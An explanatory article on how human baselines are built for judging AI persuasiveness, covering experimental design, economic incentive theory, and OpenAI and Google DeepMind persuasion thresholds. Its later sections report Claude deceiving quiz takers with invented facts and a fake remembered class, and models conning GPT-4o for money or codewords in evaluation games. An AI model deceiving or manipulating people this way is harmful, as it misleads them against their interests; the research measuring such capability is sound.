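# Incentivised human baselines for judging how persuasive AI systems are

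## What an incentivised human baseline is

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on a task that an AI system also performs, used as a reference for judging the system's score. In persuasion research, the task is to change someone's answer, attitude or action, usually in a text conversation. The baseline is incentivised when the people in it earn more the better they persuade, instead of receiving a flat fee. Much of the method comes from experimental economics, which studies decisions by putting people into simplified markets and games and paying them by results. A claim that an AI system is "more persuasive than humans" means little unless its maker specifies which humans, what they stood to gain by succeeding, and how the researchers measured success.

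### The experiment and its three arms

In the experiment, a persuader, either a person or an AI system, tries to change the mind of a participant, called the persuadee. Researchers recruit persuadees, and a computer randomly assigns each one to one of three groups, or arms. Persuadees in the AI arm talk with the AI system, those in the human arm talk with a human persuader, and in the control arm nobody tries to persuade them of anything.

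Random assignment makes the arms comparable. If persuadees could pick their partner, those who chose the AI might be younger, more curious or easier to persuade, and those traits could cause a difference between the arms. Random assignment leaves the spread of such traits to chance, so a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the conversations.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then matched the persuadee with an AI or human persuader, the two exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the persuadee rated the stance again. Persuadees in the control arm chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, which served as an active control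 (a conversation of the same kind with no persuasive aim).

A simpler control has participants answer without a partner, as a fifth of the quiz takers did in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Comparing against this solo control mixes the effect of persuasion with the effect of having a partner, because someone who is chatting may spend longer on a question or think harder about it, whatever the partner writes. An active control, in which participants have a neutral chat, removes most of this problem, provided the chat does not itself shift the answers.

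The human arm samples persuaders as well as persuadees. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, one class of persuader consisted of 132 ordinary online workers, who held 1,108 conversations, about eight each. Randomising the persuadees makes the comparison fair, but whether those workers are a sensible stand-in for "humans" depends on how the researchers recruited, prepared and paid them.

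### The persuasive effect and the AI–human gap

Write $\bar{Y}_{AI}$, $\bar{Y}_{H}$ and $\bar{Y}_{C}$ for the average outcome in the AI, human and control arms. The outcome might be agreement on a 0–100 scale or the percentage of persuadees who choose a particular answer. The persuasive effect of each kind of persuader is its arm's average minus the control average:

$$E_{AI} = \bar{Y}_{AI} - \bar{Y}_{C} \qquad\qquad E_{H} = \bar{Y}_{H} - \bar{Y}_{C}$$

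The AI–human gap is the difference between the two effects:

$$G = E_{AI} - E_{H} = \bar{Y}_{AI} - \bar{Y}_{H}$$

Both are averages because each persuadee is assigned to only one arm, so nobody can observe how the same person would have answered after a different conversation.

In an invented example, 300 persuadees, 100 in each arm, rate their agreement with the statement that public libraries should open on Sundays. After the conversations, average agreement is 50 in the control arm, 54 in the human arm and 60 in the AI arm. The human persuaders' effect is therefore 4 points and the AI's is 10, a gap of 6 points.

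The control average cancels out of the gap, as the second formula shows, and a researcher who cared only about $G$ could apparently save the money and run two arms. But suppose the human and AI averages stay at 54 and 60 while the control average varies:

| Control average | Human effect | AI effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| 50 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 60 | −6 | 0 | 6 |

In the bottom row, the AI had no effect on average, and the human persuaders drove people away from the position they were arguing for. The AI still scores 6 points higher than the humans, as it does in the other two rows. Without a control arm, the three situations look identical, even though persuasion succeeded only in the first two. Ratios are even less reliable. The AI is 2.5 times as persuasive as the humans in the middle row and 1.4 times as persuasive in the top row, although the persuadees who faced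 a persuader gave exactly the same answers in both rows.

The ratings that persuadees give before the conversation can only partly replace a control arm, because people's second answers drift even without persuasion. Extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle, and a second look at a question can change the answer. The control arm measures that drift. Initial ratings are still worth collecting because they account for much of the variation between persuadees, which makes the estimates more precise. Hackenburg and colleagues include them in their statistical model for every arm.

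In the first experiment, ordinary online workers moved persuadees 4.7 percentage points relative to control. The AI moved them 8.2 points more than the workers did, so its own effect was about 12.9 points. Elite competitive debaters had an effect of 8.3 points, and the AI beat them by 4.6, which again puts its effect at about 12.9. Since the AI's effect was the same in both comparisons, its lead was smaller against the debaters only because they were more persuasive than the workers.

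### Why a weak reference flatters the AI

Because the gap is calculated by subtracting the human average, anything that lowers that average widens the gap by the same amount. If the human persuaders in the library example had received a flat fee, found the job dull and typed short replies, leaving their persuadees at 51 instead of 54, the gap would have been 9 points instead of 6 with no change in the AI.

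The central worry about human baselines for persuasion is that unmotivated participants may inflate an AI's apparent superiority. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for paying their human persuaders by results, since a lead over people who were trying is better evidence of a real capability. The problem mainly affects the human side, because a language model writes a full-length reply whether or not anyone rewards it, while a crowd worker on an hourly rate has little reason to try hard. The control arm doesn't solve this, because it can show that the human persuaders had some effect but not how much larger the effect would have been had they cared about the outcome.

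### Induced value

Economists faced a version of this problem decades earlier. Theories of markets predict prices from what buyers and sellers want, but an experimenter cannot see what people want. Vernon Smith, who received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, got around this by having the experimenter set what participants want. *Experimental economics* (1976) starts from the premise that the behaviour of "suitably motivated" people in a laboratory can teach us about the wider economy.

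Smith (1980) illustrates the mechanism with a market example in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*. The experimenter privately tells each buyer what she will pay them for each unit they buy of an otherwise worthless commodity. Say she pays £5 for a buyer's first unit and £3 for the second. If the market price is £4, a buyer who wants money buys only one unit. The experimenter knows the demand curve because she set the payments. Smith denied that this was artificial, since a company share is also intangible and gets its value from the right to claim money with it.

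In persuasion, the persuadee's answer takes the place of the worthless commodity. A persuader may not care whether a stranger in an online chat comes to favour some policy, but a payment that rises with the stranger's agreement gives her a reason to care.

Smith wrote the best-known statement of the conditions for this to work in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*, first published in 1982. P. J. Healy restates the conditions in his university lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, using Smith's names for them.

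Nonsatiation means that participants always want more of the reward. If utility $u$ rises with money $M$, then whichever action $a$ brings in the most money also brings the most utility:

$$\arg\max_a \, u(M(a)) = \arg\max_a \, M(a)$$

The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know how much anyone values money, only that they prefer more of it to less, as nearly everyone does. A bonus with a low cap removes this incentive once persuaders reach the cap, because they can't earn more from the next conversation.

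Saliency means that the reward depends on what participants do, and that they understand how. Healy's example of a payment that fails is the show-up fee, and an hourly wage fails for the same reason. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary online workers £12 an hour plus £10 for finishing in the top tenth, and of those two sums only the £10 is salient. Their debaters could earn prizes of up to £1,000 and, on top, a payment for each conversation that rose with their effectiveness relative to the AI. (Even this is not saliency in its purest form. The debaters knew the rule, but during the first experiment they got no feedback on how persuasive they had been, so they could not tell which of their arguments were earning them money.)

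Dominance means that the reward outweighs whatever else participants care about, effort included. Let $w$ be a persuader's fixed fee, $b$ her bonus for each persuadee she moves, $p$ her chance of moving one, and $c$ what her effort costs her, expressed in money. Her net return is $w + bp - c$. Trying hard beats coasting only if

$$b\,(p_{hard} - p_{easy}) > c_{hard} - c_{easy}$$

The fixed fee has dropped out, so raising it does not increase effort under these assumptions. The effect of the bonus depends on both its size and how much trying improves the chance of success. If hard work raises that chance from 40% to 50%, a £1 bonus adds only 10p to the persuader's expected pay, and many people would rather not make the effort for that. A study can still truthfully describe such persuaders as incentivised. Economists have raised the same problem before. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental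 practices in economics*, report that when Harrison re-examined some well-known paid experiments on errors of judgement, he found that in most of them a wrong choice cost participants too little.

Money has to outweigh more than the dislike of effort. Smith's 1980 paper lists three things a participant may privately value or dislike: the process of deciding, the end result, and what happens to other people. All three apply to a persuader: the typing is tedious, she may disagree with the policy position she is arguing for, and she may dislike harming her partner. The last motive matters in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where persuaders had to argue for some wrong answers and quiz takers earned money for right ones. A scrupulous persuader might give up the bonus. Other private motives do no harm. Smith observed that the pleasure of winning causes no difficulty if it rises with the score,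 since it then adds to the incentive from the money. Competitive debaters presumably feel a good deal of that pleasure.

Smith inferred from this what he called a principle of indeterminacy. The experimenter sets the gross value of success but never observes the private costs, and so does not know the net value. A payment scheme for a human baseline can therefore show that people had a reason to try, but not how hard they tried.

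Healy also lists privacy and parallelism. Privacy means that participants see only their own payoffs, which suppresses both generosity and the wish to come first. Smith wanted this because rivalry would distort a test of market theory. Persuasion researchers have grounds for ignoring it, since someone building a demanding baseline wants people at their best and may welcome rivalry. Prizes for the top four persuaders, such as Hackenburg and colleagues offered, encourage rivalry. Parallelism means that results from the laboratory hold outside it where conditions are similar. Anyone using a baseline to judge what an AI system could do to public opinion has to rely on parallelism, though Healy points out that an experimenter who is only testing an abstract theory can do without it.

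### Pay and deception in economics and psychology

Persuasion research developed largely in psychology and communication studies, where Smith's conditions never became standard. Hertwig and Ortmann, a psychologist and an economist, compared experimental economics with neighbouring areas of psychology, chiefly research on judgement and decision-making. Economists generally paid participants according to clearly defined performance criteria, while psychologists usually paid a flat fee or gave course credit. Hertwig and Ortmann cite a search of the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 that found no experiment without performance pay. Of the 186 suitable studies they counted in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* between 1988 and 1997, 48 (26%) offered financial incentives. The share fell to 15% when they excluded studies by economists and by four psychologists known for paying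 participants.

These habits reflected different assumptions about participants. Economists treated mental effort as a scarce resource that people use where it is rewarded. They also preferred money as the reward for practical reasons, including that nearly everyone wants it and nobody tires of it halfway through a session. Psychologists tended to assume that participants were cooperative and wanted to do well anyway. The evidence on how much pay changes performance is mixed, and Hertwig and Ortmann did not treat the economists' convention as a gold standard. They proposed that researchers run experiments both with and without pay. For a human baseline, this would mean two human arms, and the difference between them would show how much of an AI's lead was due to low effort by the human participants.

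Economists also virtually never mislead participants, while psychologists, particularly social psychologists, often do. Hertwig and Ortmann object to deception on practical grounds, because participants who expect it start second-guessing the purpose of the experiment. This matters more when pay depends on performance, because a persuader who suspects that the promised bonus isn't real has no reason to work for it.

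In a persuasion experiment, the ban on deception covers what the experimenter tells participants, but not what participants tell each other. Liu and colleagues instructed persuaders to argue for the wrong answer on some questions, picked at random, and for the right answer on the rest. They told quiz takers beforehand that the partner might be a person or an AI and that the partner's input might or might not help. Both statements were true, so the researchers did not lie to the quiz takers, even though their partners could mislead them.

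One reply to the economists, *Different perspectives of human behavior entail different experimental practices* (2001), argued that their advice overlooked the different goals of economics and psychology. Reducing the scatter in the data, one of the main benefits claimed for pay, is not always desirable, because differences between individuals are useful data for psychologists. The objection also applies to persuasion research. Researchers can treat the spread among human persuaders as noise if they are asking whether an AI system beats the average person, but they need to measure it if they are asking whether the system beats the best persuaders.

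### Preregistration

Preregistration means depositing a dated public record of a study's design before collecting the data. In the pre-analysis plan, researchers fix the hypotheses, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical tests before they see any results. The plan is meant to stop them from choosing whose conversations to drop, or which comparison to call the main one, once they know which side each choice favours.

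Liu and colleagues preregistered five research questions for their first experiment, starting with whether language models are more persuasive than humans, first overall and then separately for true and false answers. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments and, separately, the tournament from which they picked their strongest lay persuaders. The rules for choosing that part of the human baseline were therefore on record before anyone competed.

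## Deciding which humans a persuasion threshold refers to

A persuasion threshold is a stated level of persuasive capability at which a developer or regulator requires action, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Persuasiveness has no natural unit, so people who write thresholds often define the level by comparison with a kind of human persuader. Their wording determines which human baseline an evaluator should build, and it can also leave a question that no human baseline could settle.

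### OpenAI's four levels

In December 2023 OpenAI published a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. Persuasion was one of its four tracked risk categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or below, so a High rating for persuasion could in principle have stopped a launch.

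OpenAI (2023) defined four levels of persuasive capability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could turn into a cheap commodity. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one grassroots conversation or a highly polished podcast, is normally rare and takes a lot of human work. A model could produce anything up to its own level for almost nothing. The levels therefore needed human examples, and three of the four have one.

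| Level | What the model must match or achieve | Can an evaluator test it against people? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Yes |
| Medium | Typical human-written content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical, randomly assigned person | Yes |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Only in part |
| Critical | Convincing almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | No, because the standard is absolute |

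OpenAI's Medium threshold is easy to turn into an experiment, since researchers can recruit ordinary people and randomly assign them others to persuade. But its two examples set different standards. The op-ed comes from a practised writer with an editor, while the randomly assigned person may have no skill at all but can answer objections as they come up. A model might match one and not the other, and OpenAI did not say whether it had to match both, or what the typical person stood to gain by persuading anyone.

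For its High threshold, OpenAI asked for "empirically comparable" effectiveness, so it evidently intended to measure it. It did not define a country-wide change agent, but presumably meant someone like a national politician or the leader of a mass movement. There are too few of these people to sample, and much of their influence comes from office, fame, organisation and years of press coverage. A prime minister typing anonymously to strangers would lose most of that influence. An evaluator can still compare the AI with the most persuasive people who will take part, but outperforming them would only show that the AI is more skilled in that setting.

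Critical needs no human persuaders. An evaluator would measure how much the AI raised the share of persuadees who took the self-damaging action. OpenAI called a model at this level a "superhuman persuasive threat", but outperforming humans is not enough to reach it. A model could beat every human alive at shifting opinions about bus fares and still be unable to talk anyone into emptying a bank account. (Researchers could not ethically run that second test at full stakes anyway.)

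OpenAI committed to testing models in their "worst known case", with tailored prompts and with versions specially trained for misuse that had no safeguards, but it did not commit to getting the best performance from the humans. Following the beta framework exactly would therefore mean comparing an AI system at its best with people performing as they typically do. That is reasonable if the question is what a malicious user gains over ordinary persuasion, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the system is more capable than people.

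### The ratings of o1 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI applied the levels in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) reported four persuasion evaluations, only one of which had a human baseline.

That evaluation used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. A user posts an opinion with reasons, others try to argue the user out of it, and the user awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, and had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators then read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades.

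The result was a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. Leaving ties aside, an AI that wrote exactly as persuasively as the humans would score 50%. o1 and the other recent models scored roughly 80–90%. OpenAI defined clear superhuman performance as above the 95th percentile, and none of these models reached it.

OpenAI rated o1 Medium on the grounds that its arguments were about as persuasive as human-written text on the same topics and that it did not outperform top human writers. The first reason is hard to reconcile with a score of 80–90%, which is well above parity. The second compares o1 with top human writers, whom the definition of High does not mention. OpenAI had tied High to the country-wide change agent, and writing a reply that beats 19 out of 20 Reddit comments falls far short of that standard. The models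 had passed the human example for Medium, but the example for High had no score attached, so OpenAI had to use some judgement.

The people behind this baseline were also atypical. They had chosen to spend their free time arguing on a forum devoted to changing minds, and OpenAI picked replies that were already persuasive, so the baseline is more demanding than a random draw from the population would be. But they were writing for no reward except perhaps a delta, and no experimenter had given them a reason to work harder. OpenAI mentioned no pay for the writers or evaluators.

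The other three evaluations had no human persuaders:

| Evaluation | Who judged or responded | Human comparison | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Human evaluators | Existing Reddit replies | About 80–90th percentile | Not reported |
| Political social media messages | Human evaluators | None | Won 47.1% of pairings with GPT-4o | Not reported |
| MakeMePay | GPT-4o | None | Received a payment in 27% of conversations | 57% |
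| MakeMeSay | GPT-4o | None | About 20% above GPT-4o | 72% success |

In the test of political messages, people read two short messages by different models and picked the more persuasive one. The figure for o1 comes from a version without safeguards, because the finished model refused the task. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been told it has received $100. In MakeMeSay, the model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without letting it work out the word. Games like these counted as persuasion because OpenAI's persuasion category included deception and social engineering.

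OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, published in early 2025, no longer included a human baseline. It reported only the two games against GPT-4o and again gave a rating of Medium. GPT-4.5 was paid more often than any other model tested, partly because it used the tactic of asking for just $2 or $3. Another OpenAI system, deep research, received fewer payments but more money in total. These scores rank OpenAI's models against each other, but because no person took part in the games, they cannot show whether any of the models is as persuasive as a typical person, which is what Medium was supposed to mean.

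OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in the same card. It said it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion risk also depends on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and presented to people over time.

### The removal of persuasion in 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta framework with a second version that no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools available in, for example, 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

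OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

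OpenAI's decision may have rested on the severity criterion. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A manipulated election need not cause either. If that was the reason, no human baseline could have changed the decision, because a system could out-argue every campaigner in the country and still fall outside the definition. Persuasion fits the "net new" criterion better, since human-quality conversation for a tiny fraction of what it costs to hire a person was not available in 2021.

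OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels from every category, explaining that they had played no operational role. The beta framework referred to a typical person in its Medium level, so that reference would have disappeared even if OpenAI had kept persuasion as a category.

The new framework divided safety and security experts, Fortune (2025) reported. Some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily and for its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected in detail to how the framework treats persuasion. He pointed out that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its class for risks not yet ready for tracking. He accepted that society has to deal with the milder risks, but argued that no response by society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that a company has to start measuring a danger well before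 it arrives.

He also attacked the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. People whom an AI has persuaded may not want the harm undone, and the AI could persuade them that it is not especially persuasive. His argument is strongest for models far more persuasive than the o1 and GPT-4.5 evaluations had found. Still, the criterion has a gap, because a harm can be reversible in principle even when the people who would have to reverse it no longer want to.

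OpenAI did not bring persuasion back as a tracked category in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, were still biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had also revised the Model Spec in October, and according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should now help users make their own decisions. That rule covers how a model should behave and sets no capability level that a human baseline could be used to test.

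### Harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind and in the EU Code

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy similar in purpose to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind (2025) set the level at manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

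The word "additional" in this definition requires an evaluator to estimate how much harm there would have been without the model. The definition doesn't mention human persuaders. Evidence that a model is more persuasive than a sample of people in a chat experiment is relevant, but it isn't enough to make that estimate. The definition also doesn't quantify "substantially". A shift of three percentage points might decide a close election but make little difference to how a group of savers invests its pensions.

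The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as one of several systemic risks. This risk covers strategic distortion of what people believe or do, whether the target is a large population or a few powerful decision-makers. The Code does not specify a human comparison group, and it lets developers define their own risk tiers.

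In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the first three risks, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring models after release may deal with the risk better than evaluating them beforehand. A company can therefore recognise manipulation as a systemic risk without setting a threshold that an experiment could show a model has crossed.

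### Four human references

The wordings above imply four different reference points: an average layperson, working professionals, the best available persuaders, and the persuasion people would encounter without the AI.

In the invented library experiment from the previous section, the AI had an effect of 10 percentage points and the human persuaders had an effect of 4. Suppose those humans were average laypeople, and the researchers now add professional canvassers, who achieve 7 points, and the most persuasive people they can find, who achieve 11. The AI beats the laypeople by 6 points and the canvassers by 3, but loses to the most persuasive people by 1. A newspaper could truthfully report that the AI is more or less persuasive than humans, depending on which group it chose for the comparison.

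A comparison with average laypeople shows whether talking to the AI is more likely to change someone's mind than talking to an ordinary person. This threshold is close to OpenAI's old Medium level. The comparison also indicates what an unskilled person would gain by letting the AI do the talking. However, it is a low bar, since most people have never had to persuade strangers of anything.

Working professionals are the right reference for asking whether a campaign, a charity or a gang of fraudsters could replace its staff with the system and do at least as well. OpenAI justified its Medium level in these terms, comparing a model at that level to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", although the level itself referred to a typical person.

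To support a claim that a system is superhuman, researchers must compare it with the best available people. Societies have had a long time to get used to gifted salesmen and demagogues, but not to a system that is more persuasive than them. The winner of a contest among a hundred online workers is only the best of those hundred. Hackenburg and colleagues went further by recruiting elite debaters, though debaters excel at a particular kind of argument.

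Comparing the AI with what people would otherwise meet answers the question in Google DeepMind's definition, namely what difference the system makes. The reference is an average over all the persuasion that the AI displaces. If a share $p_k$ of people would have met persuasion of type $k$, with effect $E_k$, then the effect without the AI is

$$E_0 = \sum_k p_k E_k$$

Suppose that without the AI, 90% of the town's residents would hear nothing about library hours, 8% would read a leaflet with an effect of 1 point, and 2% would meet a canvasser with an effect of 7 points. Then $E_0$ is 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22 points. If the AI talks to every resident instead, and works as well on them as it did in the experiment, it adds 9.78 points to average agreement in the town. If it only takes over the canvassers' conversations, it adds 3 points for 2% of residents, or 0.06 points across the town. The added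 effect is more than 160 times larger in the first case, although the AI is equally persuasive in both.

An experiment can estimate the effects $E_k$ but not the shares $p_k$, which have to come from surveys or records of real campaigns. This makes the last reference the most informative about harm and the hardest to determine.

The choice also affects how to pay the human persuaders. Researchers who want to know what laypeople, professionals or the best persuaders are capable of should pay them for success, so that low effort does not make the AI look more persuasive by comparison. If the aim is instead to compare the AI with what it would replace, the study should use the incentives that exist outside the laboratory. For example, if real canvassers earn an hourly wage with no bonus, the study should pay its canvassers the same way, even though a bonus might make them more persuasive.

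A threshold that settled these matters in advance would need a longer definition than any of OpenAI's levels. A testable version of Medium might require action once a model is at least as persuasive as paid humans in text conversations of up to 15 minutes with randomly assigned adults. The humans would be adults drawn from the same population and paid for each success. The definition would still need a margin (the smallest difference that matters) and a rule for handling statistical uncertainty.

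### The objection from exposure

Even a well-specified comparison with humans leaves out how many people the persuasion reaches. This is the objection in the title of Ben Tappin's 2025 paper, *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*. In the simplest case, the number of people whose answer changes is the number reached multiplied by the effect per person. An advert that persuades 0.5% of the 2 million people it reaches changes 10,000 answers. An AI that persuades 10% of the people it talks to is twenty times as persuasive, but if it talks to only 5,000 people, it changes 500 answers.

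Experiments don't show how much exposure a system would get, because they supply it. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had signed up, but outside a study a person can close the window after the first message. Being more persuasive than humans is therefore not sufficient for large-scale harm. It isn't necessary either, because a system slightly less persuasive than a human canvasser could do more damage than all the canvassers in a country if it held enough conversations.

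The best reply is that a human baseline is meant to measure only the effect per person, which must be multiplied by reach to estimate harm. If that effect is near zero, no amount of reach will matter. A developer can also measure it before release, when nobody yet knows how many people will use the system or for what. Monitoring after release, which OpenAI prefers, can measure actual exposure, but only once it has begun.

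The beta framework contained another answer, because OpenAI included cost in its definition of persuasive capability. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their online workers, a conversation of median length (14 minutes) costs £2.80 in wages, and a million of them cost £2.8 million before any bonus. This expense is one reason campaigns ration personal conversations. A human baseline shows which kind of human persuader an AI system can match, and therefore which kind of persuasion wages no longer limit. On this view, matching people is already significant, and a threshold for mass persuasion should not require the AI to beat them.

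This answers the point about cost better than the point about attention. Even if conversations are inexpensive, people must be willing to have them, and a model that is persuasive in a laboratory does not necessarily have an audience outside it. For mass persuasion, an evaluator therefore needs a separate estimate of reach before drawing conclusions about harm from an AI–human gap. The objection is much weaker when the target is one official with access to secrets or one pensioner with savings, because the exposure is a single conversation or a series of them and the outcome depends almost entirely on how persuasive the system is.

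## Choosing what to measure

How much a persuader affects each person depends partly on which outcome researchers measure. A conversation about vaccines could change what someone believes about side effects, how they feel about vaccination, whether they book an appointment, or what they think of the person they talked to. These outcomes don't always change together, and an AI system could outperform human persuaders on one but do worse on another.

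Persuasion researchers mostly choose among four kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Example | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to verifiable questions | Picking the right answer in a paid quiz | Whether persuasion left people better or worse informed | People have little attachment to their answers, and easy questions leave little room for improvement |
| Stated attitudes | Rating agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 | Changes of view where no answer is correct | Ratings cost nothing to give, so people may try to please the researchers, and the change may fade |
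| Costly actions | Giving part of a bonus to charity | Whether people will give something up | The cost is usually tiny, and one action may not predict another |
| Judges' ratings | Naming the winner of a debate | How good an argument seems to an audience | Judges can admire an argument that leaves their own view unchanged |

### A quiz with money on both sides

Researchers can pay persuadees for being right when questions have verifiable answers, which they cannot do with opinions. Liu and colleagues used such questions to put money at stake for both persuaders and persuadees. In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 people in the United States and randomly assigned 888 to be quiz takers and 354 to be persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone as the control group, 354 talked with a human persuader, and 354 talked with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

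Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were true-or-false trivia. Others, which the researchers called illusion questions, paired the right answer with an invented one, such as New Zealand with "New Tasmania". The rest were forecasts, so nobody could look up the answer. One example was whether it would rain in Phoenix on a day two weeks away.

Persuaders argued for the wrong answer on randomly chosen questions (deceptive persuasion) and for the right one on the rest (truthful persuasion). They received the correct answers to the trivia and illusion questions and, for the forecasts, the trend over the previous two weeks. After the two exchanged short messages, the quiz taker chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful persuaders earned a bonus.

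Both human and AI persuaders lied inventively. One human persuader tried to convince a quiz taker that Darwin's ship was not the Beagle but the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude claimed that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour, and said it remembered this from a history of science class.

The researchers measured two outcomes. The compliance rate is the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was promoting, and accuracy is the share of correct answers.

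| | Claude | Human persuaders | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | – |
| Compliance, truthful | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Compliance, deceptive | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Accuracy, truthful | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy, deceptive | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Claude achieved higher overall compliance than the paid humans, by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Claude also had a larger effect on accuracy, raising it by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowering it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The humans changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

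Compliance rates are easy to misread because they include people who would have given the same answer anyway. A quiz taker who already knows that New Zealand lies southeast of Australia complies with a truthful persuader without changing their mind. Since 70.2% of the control group's answers were correct, a persuader who said nothing would have achieved roughly 70% compliance on truthful questions and 30% on deceptive ones, or 50% overall. The human persuaders' compliance rate of 59.9% is therefore only about 10 points higher than it would have been without any persuasion.

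The forecasting questions make this calculation rough. For these, Liu and colleagues counted a quiz taker as complying with truthful persuasion if the answer matched the recent trend, but 4 of the 18 outcomes went against the trend. On those four questions, a "deceptive" persuader was unwittingly steering people towards the right answer. Excluding all the forecasting questions does not weaken the result, and Claude's overall lead becomes 7.8 points.

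Accuracy can also mislead if researchers don't separate truthful from deceptive persuasion. In the human arm, accuracy was 78.0% under truthful persuasion and 62.4% under deceptive persuasion. The average is 70.2%, exactly the control group's score, which on its own would suggest that human persuaders had no effect. Quiz takers who talked with Claude also scored close to the control group on average, at just under 69%, but they reported 78.9% confidence in their answers, against 66.5% for those who worked alone.

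People with a partner also had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while solo quiz takers could move on after 20 seconds. The extra time may explain some of the gain under truthful persuasion, but it cannot easily explain the losses under deceptive persuasion.

### Room for improvement

Relative to the largest change possible, both Claude and the human persuaders were more effective when they told the truth. In the control group, 70.2% of answers were already correct, so truthful persuasion could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while deceptive persuasion could lower it by as much as 70.2. Claude achieved 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible drop, and the humans achieved 26% and 11%. The compliance figures don't adjust for these limits. They make Claude look better at deceiving people than at helping them, because it led the humans by 10.3 points on deceptive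 questions and by only 3.5 on truthful ones.

The ceiling also squeezes the gap between persuaders. Odds make this clearer than percentages. The odds of compliance are the chance that the persuadee complies divided by the chance that they don't. Suppose the AI multiplies those odds by 1.5 compared with a human persuader:

| Human compliance | Human odds | AI odds | AI compliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
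| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 9 | 13.5 | 93% | 3 points |

The AI has the same advantage in both rows, but the gap in points is three times larger in the first.

Liu and colleagues removed the 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group had answered correctly, then analysed the odds of compliance. Claude multiplied those odds by nearly the same amount in truthful persuasion (1.54) as in deceptive persuasion (1.64). Most of its apparent skill at deception therefore comes from deception having more room to change people's answers.

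The result for truthful persuasion was weaker in a simpler check that compared plain percentages on the same reduced set of questions. Claude's lead fell from 3.5 to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. If easy questions had been holding the lead down, removing them should have widened it. The claim that Claude is better than paid people at leading others to the truth is the least secure of the quiz results, while its lead in deception held up in every check.

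Liu and colleagues suggest that future researchers choose questions that the control group gets right about half the time, so that accuracy has equal room to rise or fall. But in a two-option quiz, people also score 50% on average by guessing. Someone who has no idea of the answer has no view for a persuader to overcome, whereas most persuasion that matters concerns subjects on which people already have one.

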